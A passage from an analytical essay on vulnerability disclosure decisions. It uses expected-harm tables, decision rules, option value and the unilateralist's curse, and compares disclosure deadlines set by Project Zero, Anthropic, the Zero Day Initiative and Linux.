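Taking the geometric mean of 1% and 20% and calculating everything else from it does not improve the evidence. If the true rate is 20%, coordinated disclosure reduces expected harm by 77% compared with silence, but if it is 1%, disclosure more than triples the harm. The 21% figure does not show that either outcome is possible.

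### Objections to publishing the numbers

Some critics say, with some justification, that numbers give guesses an authority they don't deserve. Newspapers treated the $138 billion as a fact, and NIU reports the complaint that even confidence levels suggest too much precision. Giving a wide range may not be enough to warn readers. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of a range, people found the number about equally uncertain.

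But a finder who replaces the number with "unlikely" still acts on a guess about the probability, and readers can no longer see what it is. A better remedy is to say what each end of the range would mean for the decision, as the model statement does with its 4%, so that readers don't have to judge the width for themselves.

The critics are right when nobody can estimate a quantity even roughly. For such cases, Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to describe the evidence and the level of agreement without giving a confidence level. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to mean "we don't know". A finder in this position can still publish the break-even value and say they don't know whether the true value is above or below it.

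The other objection is that a candid statement can help attackers. They can learn how much effort to expect from "our search took four months", and how long they will have to exploit the flaw from "half of users took four months to install the last fix". An estimate that an AI model could find the flaw in a day would encourage them to try.

The finder can keep two records. The full record contains every estimate, its evidence and any disagreements, and goes to the maker and to an independent body such as CERT/CC. The public record can be much shorter, giving the product affected, what users should do, a rough statement of the danger and the date the full record will appear. It may leave things out, but it must not give an impression that the full record would contradict. If the product's name would reveal too much, the finder can withhold it until users can install a fix.

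The finder can publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the full record on the first day, so that nobody can improve the estimates later without being noticed. The fingerprint is a short code calculated from the file, and changing a single letter of the file changes the code. When the record comes out, anyone can recalculate the code and confirm that the estimates are the original ones.

The joint statement by Anthropic and OpenAI in December 2026 resembles the shorter record. But the companies set no date for releasing the details they withheld, so outsiders cannot know when, or whether, they will be able to check the companies' judgement.

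## Choosing when the estimates disagree

Suppose two advisers with equally good track records study the software flaw from the earlier example. One puts the yearly rediscovery rate, r, at 1% and the other at 20%. They may never agree, but the finder still has to choose between secrecy, immediate publication and coordinated disclosure.

### Three decision rules

The most common rule is to choose the option with the lowest expected harm, weighting each estimate by its probability. A more cautious finder can choose the option whose worst result is least harmful. The finder can also minimise regret, which is the extra harm an option causes compared with the best option for the true value of r. If r is 20%, for example, secrecy causes 184 units of harm and coordinated disclosure, the best option, causes 42, so the regret from secrecy is 142.

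The table applies all three rules to the expected-harm model, giving each adviser a 50% chance of being right.

| Option | Harm if r is 1% | Harm if r is 20% | Expected harm | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 12 | 184 | 98 | 184 | 142 |
| Immediate publication | 65 | 65 | 65 | 65 | 53 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 41 | 42 | 41.5 | 42 | 29 |

Coordinated disclosure has the lowest figure in each of the last three columns, so the finder can choose it without deciding which adviser to believe or which rule is right.

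The rules can also give different answers. Suppose users take 18 months on average, instead of six, to install a fix, and everything else stays the same.

| Option | Harm if r is 1% | Harm if r is 20% | Expected harm | Worst case | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 12 | 184 | 98 | 184 | 49 |
| Immediate publication | 159 | 159 | 159 | 159 | 146 |
| Coordinated disclosure | 134 | 135 | 135 | 135 | 122 |

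Secrecy now has the lowest expected harm and the smallest regret, but coordinated disclosure still has the best worst case. A finder who follows the worst-case rule would disclose, although disclosure has lower expected harm only if the 20% estimate is more than about 71% likely to be right. The worst-case rule is also very sensitive to the highest estimate. If the second adviser had said 10% instead of 20%, the worst case for secrecy would be 107, and secrecy would be best under all three rules.

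The worst-case and regret rules ignore probability. Suppose the finder in the first table learns something that cuts the chance that the 20% estimate is right from 50% to 10%. Expected harm from secrecy falls to 29, compared with 41 for coordinated disclosure, but the worst-case and regret rules still favour disclosure.

A finder who can defend even rough probabilities should therefore use expected harm, and check the inputs when the rules disagree. The worst-case rule is more attractive when nobody can defend any probability and one option could lead to an irreparable disaster. But it gives little guidance when both options could lead to disaster, as may be the case in biology. Publication might help someone start an epidemic, while secrecy might prevent the development of a vaccine that would have stopped one.

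### What it is worth to find out

The finder could also try to learn r before choosing. If r turned out to be 1%, the finder would keep the flaw secret, with an expected harm of 12. If it turned out to be 20%, the finder would choose coordinated disclosure, with an expected harm of 42. Each has a 50% chance, so expected harm would be 27 instead of 41.5. Learning r would therefore reduce expected harm by about 14 units, minus any harm from the delay. Spending three months investigating before telling the maker would add only about 1 unit of harm, and even less if the maker worked on the fix in the meantime.

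No real test reveals r with certainty, and an imperfect test may be worth nothing. Suppose the finder asks a public AI model to look for the flaw. If r is 1%, the model finds it 10% of the time. If r is 20%, the model finds it 80% of the time. When the model fails, the chance that r is 20% drops from 50% to 18%. That is just above the 17% at which coordinated disclosure becomes better than secrecy. The finder would therefore choose coordinated disclosure whether or not the model found the flaw, so the test would be worth nothing. If the model instead found the flaw 95% of the time when r is 20%, a failure would lower that chance to 5%. The finder would then choose secrecy, and the test would be worth about 9 units.

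A finder can test this by running several public models on the actual code, many times each. The test requires prompts that don't hint at where the flaw is. An open-weight model on the finder's own machine is safer than a hosted one, whose operator might see the result.

The finder can also ask the maker, or a coordinator such as CERT/CC, whether anyone else has reported the flaw. A duplicate report is strong evidence for the higher rate. One is about 20 times as likely to arrive in any given month if r is 20% as if r is 1%, so it raises the chance of the higher rate from 50% to 95%. Not finding a duplicate is much weaker evidence. After a year without one, the chance of the higher rate is still 45%, and it would take more than eight years to fall below 17%. A finder who concludes that a flaw must be hard to find because nobody else has reported it is therefore usually claiming too much.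 Attackers don't report the flaws they find, so the finder should also ask security companies to search old logs for signs of the attack.

### Why waiting has a value

A finder who keeps a finding secret can still publish it later, but cannot withdraw it once it is published. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, studied the same asymmetry in decisions about developing land. A planner who preserves a valley this year can still build on it next year, after learning more about its worth. The OECD uses their term "quasi-option value" for the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible step. Delay has this value only if there is uncertainty, the step cannot be undone, and there is a chance to learn something in the meantime.

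Suppose the maker of the flawed software has gone out of business, so coordinated disclosure is impossible, but volunteers would write a fix within three months of publication. A finder who must make a final decision now should publish, because expected harm is 65, compared with 98 for permanent secrecy. Now suppose the finder can learn r by waiting three months. If r is 1%, the finder keeps the flaw secret, and expected harm is 12. If r is 20%, the finder publishes three months late, and expected harm is about 66. The average is 39, so waiting reduces expected harm by 26 units. Without the new information, waiting would slightly increase expected harm.

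*Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) shows that in a yes-or-no decision like this one, the option value cannot exceed the value of the information gained by waiting. Waiting therefore has no option value if nobody is looking for new information, and someone who wants to wait should be able to say what they expect to learn and how it could change the decision.

The argument also depends on how the information arrives. As Hanemann (1985) pointed out in *Quasi-Option Value*, Arrow and Fisher assumed that it comes with time, whatever the planner does. Some facts about a flaw do arrive this way, such as whether a new AI model can find it. Other facts come out only if the finder acts. A maker cannot say how long a fix will take until somebody reports the flaw, and nobody can measure how quickly users install the fix until it is released.

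Defenders cannot recover the time they lose while the finder waits. If the finder in the example needed a year to learn r, expected harm would be 44, still less than the 65 from publishing at once. If it took three years, expected harm would be 77. The two options have equal expected harm at a delay of about 2.4 years.

Climate policy has a similar conflict, because emissions are largely irreversible too. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) works through a simple model in which irreversible damage, if large enough, outweighs the value of waiting for better information. It reports that studies with realistic inputs usually favour acting early. A weak cipher is closer to climate policy than to the land example, because eavesdroppers record more messages with every month of delay.

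### When several people hold the same finding

So far, we have assumed that a single finder decides whether to publish. If several groups hold the same finding and any of them can publish it, the group most optimistic about publishing decides for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016) that such groups will publish too often even if they are all unbiased and care only about the common good.

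Suppose publishing a finding has a true value of −1, so it would do more harm than good. Five laboratories estimate this value independently and get −2.1, −1.4, −0.9, −0.6 and +0.2. Their average is −0.96, very close to the true value, but the fifth laboratory publishes because its own estimate is positive.

This is not an unlucky example. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, each laboratory has a 16% chance of wrongly getting a positive value. The chance that at least one of the five does so is

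1 − 0.84⁵ = 58%.

With ten laboratories, it is 82%. The same thing happens at auctions, where the winner is often the bidder who overestimated the prize the most, so experienced bidders bid less than their own estimates. A laboratory can make a similar adjustment by asking what the finding is probably worth if every other holder has decided not to publish it.

Bostrom and colleagues calculated how high an estimate each holder should require before publishing, assuming that true values are positive as often as negative and vary about as much as the errors do. The threshold is 0.54 with two holders and 1 with four. The table uses a threshold of 1 for the five laboratories and compares it with other rules.

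| Rule for five holders | Chance of publication if the true value is −1 | Chance of publication if the true value is +1 |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone may publish | 58% | Almost 100% |
| Anyone may publish if their own estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |
| Everyone must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

The last row shows the opposite error. When any one holder can veto publication, the most pessimistic holder decides, and the group suppresses a beneficial finding 58% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues treat this as the same problem in reverse. The PHP team's repair stalled in a similar way when it needed a consensus, and a software maker that could postpone publication forever would also have a veto.

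The most obvious remedy is to share evidence, though for a dangerous finding that may be the very disclosure in dispute. Holders who cannot talk to each other can set a threshold for publishing, or imagine how a majority of them would vote and follow that. Holders can also hand the decision to an institution. In 1974, American microbiologists agreed to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms until they could discuss safety together. The pause lasted until the Asilomar conference in February 1975, which produced guidelines for continuing the work.

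A vote limited to those able to publish leaves out the people an attack would harm, as well as researchers who avoided the work because they thought it was dangerous. Votes, like expert panels, also help less when everyone relies on the same evidence.

Some critics think society needs more unilateral action, as the title of a forum post, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, suggests. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked secret documents about the Vietnam War, probably against his colleagues' wishes. They accept that mavericks may have done more good than harm, but suggest that people remember the successes better. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, adds that institutions often catch individual mistakes. A chemist can safely send a doubtful drug candidate on for testing because the tests take years and others will review the results.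 Armstrong thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, where no such checks exist. Publishing a dual-use finding belongs with these cases, since nobody can undo it afterwards.

The model has a more specific weakness for dual-use findings, which is that it keeps the value of publishing fixed as more groups learn of the finding. But if ten groups have found the same flaw independently, attackers have probably found it too, and secrecy protects users less. A finder who learns that others know about the flaw should therefore be more suspicious of their own optimism, but should also expect publication to do less harm. The second effect can easily be larger for a software flaw that common tools detect. For a pathogen that only a few specialist laboratories could make, the curse is the greater worry.

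### The estimates inside a deadline

Most people who find software flaws do none of these calculations. They follow a fixed deadline, which someone else chose using assumptions about attackers and makers. *SoK* points out that the usual 90-day deadline is based on the assumption that nobody else is likely to find a flaw before the maker fixes it. Google (2015) defended the same deadline by assuming nearly the opposite, that advanced attackers often already know of a flaw in a high-profile target. People can therefore keep using a deadline for years without agreeing on why it is the right length.

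Two organisations changed their disclosure deadlines in November 2026 and explained why. Until then, Google's Project Zero had followed its *90+30 policy*, which gave makers 90 days to release a fix and users another 30 days to install it before the team published the details. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that the team will now publish every flaw 90 days after reporting it, whether or not a fix exists. The period will shrink to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 days on 3 January 2028. She argues that several people, including attackers, are now more likely to find the same flaw, and that attackers can study a patch so quickly that the extra 30 days create "a false sense of secrecy".

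Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) came out three days later. From 1 January 2027, makers will get 30 days for high-severity and critical flaws and 45 days for the rest. Anthropic says the old policies were based on two assumptions that are no longer true: that people would write the fixes and that rediscovery was unlikely. It reports more rediscovery but gives no rate.

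The two policies differ on how long attackers need to work out a flaw once its fix is out. Silvanovich treats this time as zero, while Anthropic will withhold full technical details for 30 days after a patch. Withholding them makes sense only if they would help some attackers who could not work them out from the patch. Each view may be right about some attackers, and the better choice depends on which group does more harm.

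They also disagree about severity. Silvanovich argues that severity affects only the damage a flaw can do, not the chance that attackers will find it. The expected-harm model supports her, because the yearly harm does not change how the options rank. But a maker with too few programmers has to decide which flaws to fix first, and Anthropic's shorter period for serious flaws helps with that decision.

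To see what rediscovery rate a deadline implies, consider a flaw that still has no fix when the deadline arrives. Publishing exposes all users to attack, but it may lead the maker to fix the flaw sooner. The older study of patch releases mentioned earlier implies that publicity cuts the remaining wait by about 60%. If attackers act at once, publishing causes about 40% as much harm as waiting would if attackers already knew of the flaw. So publishing is better only if the chance that they already know is above 40%. The next table gives the rediscovery rate at which that chance reaches 40% on the day of the deadline.

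| Rule | Time before publication | Independent discoveries by attackers per year |
|---|---|---|
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | 1.6 |
| Project Zero, now | 90 days | 2.1 |
| Project Zero, from February 2027 | 60 days | 3.1 |
| Anthropic, less serious flaws, from January 2027 | 45 days | 4.1 |
| Anthropic, serious flaws, from January 2027 | 30 days | 6.2 |
| Project Zero, from January 2028 | 30 days | 6.2 |
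| Linux, flaws found with AI | None (calculated for one day) | About 190 |

These rates are far above those in the older records. RAND's estimate is about 0.06 a year, and even the Android flaws with many duplicates had a rate of only about 0.9. The PHP case gives a rate of about five, but it is a poor guide to other flaws.

So these deadlines are hard to justify by the harm that publishing an unfixed flaw prevents, and easier to justify as a threat that makes the maker finish the fix in time, as in Arora, Telang and Xu's model. But the threat has to work on most makers. Suppose a maker that would have taken 90 days now gets 30. If it meets the new deadline, attackers have 60 fewer days to find the flaw before the fix. If it misses the deadline, its users face attacks on a public flaw until the fix is ready. At the Android rate, the shorter deadline reduces harm before the fix only if at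 least about two thirds of such makers meet it. At RAND's rate, about 98% would have to.

Judging by its record in 2026, Chrome could probably meet a 30-day deadline for most AI-found flaws, but many vendors in the Zero Day Initiative's records would have to become several times faster to do the same. This is why Project Zero is shortening the deadline gradually. Vendors had warned Silvanovich that they might neglect more serious flaws reported by others to meet a tight deadline, or give up on deadlines they could not meet.

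The Zero Day Initiative's *Disclosure Policy* implies that makers are slower and rediscovery is less common. If a maker has neither a fix nor a good reason for the delay after 120 days, the organisation publishes a limited advisory with advice on protection. Its *New disclosure timelines for bugs from faulty patches* says it shortened this period from 180 days after studying its own records, and that the change helped reduce the time makers took to fix flaws. The organisation allows only 30 to 90 days when an earlier patch was faulty, which makes sense because attackers who have studied that patch already know where to look.

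Linux's maintainers made the strongest assumption. On 9 May 2026, Tarreau (2026), in *Documentation*, proposed that anyone who finds a bug with the help of AI must treat it as public, and the Linux kernel's *Security bugs* page now includes this rule. Its stated reason is that several researchers find such bugs at about the same time, "often on the same day". In April, Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps to maintain Linux, had written on a mailing list hosted by Openwall that duplicates were arriving within the few days it took to accept a fix. If half of these bugs have a second finder within three days, the rediscovery rate is about 84 a year for each bug.

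That is less than half the break-even rate in the table, but the rule is less drastic than it sounds. Finders must leave the reproducer, the input that triggers the bug, out of their public report and give it to maintainers privately on request. The maintainers also accept fixes within days, so a bug is public and unfixed for only a short time. They argue that open discussion improves fixes because more people can point out problems. The rule would be much riskier for a maker that needs 100 days to fix a bug.

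For bugs that people find without AI, the maintainers will hold back a finished fix for up to seven days, or 14 in exceptional cases, so that large organisations can test it and prepare to install it. They count the days from when the fix is ready, whereas Project Zero counts from the report. Counting from the fix protects users of slow vendors from early publication but doesn't push those vendors to work faster.

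### Plans that change with the evidence

Because r is so uncertain, a single fixed date is a poor choice. The finder can instead set a date and decide in advance which events would change it. The following example uses the flaw from the worked example and a deadline of 120 days.

| Date or event | What the finder does |
|---|---|
| Day 0 | Sends the maker a full report and tells nobody else |
| No reply by day 15 | Asks a coordinator such as CERT/CC to contact the maker |
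| Days 45 and 90 | Reviews the maker's progress and asks about duplicate reports |
| A much better public AI model comes out | Repeats the search for the flaw within a week |
| Somebody else reports the flaw, or a public AI model finds it without hints | Moves the deadline to 30 days from then, unless it is already closer |
| The repaired code becomes public | Asks the maker to release the update at once and warns users |
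| Attackers break into a real system using the flaw | Tells users immediately how to protect themselves, and publishes the flaw within seven days |
| Day 120, with a fix due on a firm date within two weeks | Extends the deadline once, if nobody else has found the flaw |
| 30 days after the fix | Publishes the working method |

The seven days match Anthropic's limit for flaws under attack. Anthropic also agrees on longer periods for software that is hard to update, such as critical infrastructure, and for flaws that require a change to a technical standard. Project Zero has also made rare exceptions, including for the processor flaws Spectre and Meltdown. A plan for such a flaw should set later dates, but the same events should bring those dates forward.

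Releasing information in stages can put pressure on a maker before the deadline. In a trial that Willis (2025) announced, Project Zero began publishing the maker's name, the affected product and the deadline within about a week of each report. This tells customers that a flaw exists without describing it. But the PHP case showed that such a hint can now be enough for a skilled team with a good AI model to find the flaw. The finder in the example therefore waits until a fix is available or the deadline arrives to name the product, unless attacks begin first.

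Each stage needs a different amount of evidence. Syed and Khan suggest that a responsible person should be allowed to send a private report based on credible but incomplete evidence, whereas a public notice needs more checks and approval from several people. In an emergency, whoever is on call could approve a shorter warning that contains only what defenders need. They also propose that an approval lapse if the evidence, text or recipient list changes, so that permission to warn ten companies can't be used to warn everyone.

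The plan should also specify who can end the embargo early. If the finder, the maker and a coordinator could each do so alone, the unilateralist's curse would apply. With the same errors as before, the chance that at least one of them would wrongly publish a finding worth −1 is 40%. If two of the three must agree, that chance falls to 7%, and the chance of wrongly blocking a finding worth +1 is also 7%. Requiring all three to agree would raise the chance of wrongly blocking it to 40%.

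Finally, the parties should agree in advance on what counts as an attack, to avoid a dispute like the one between Chainguard and the PHP Foundation. In the example, a suspicious request to a decoy server would lead to a search of other companies' logs and perhaps a private warning to defenders. Only a confirmed break-in would start the seven days.
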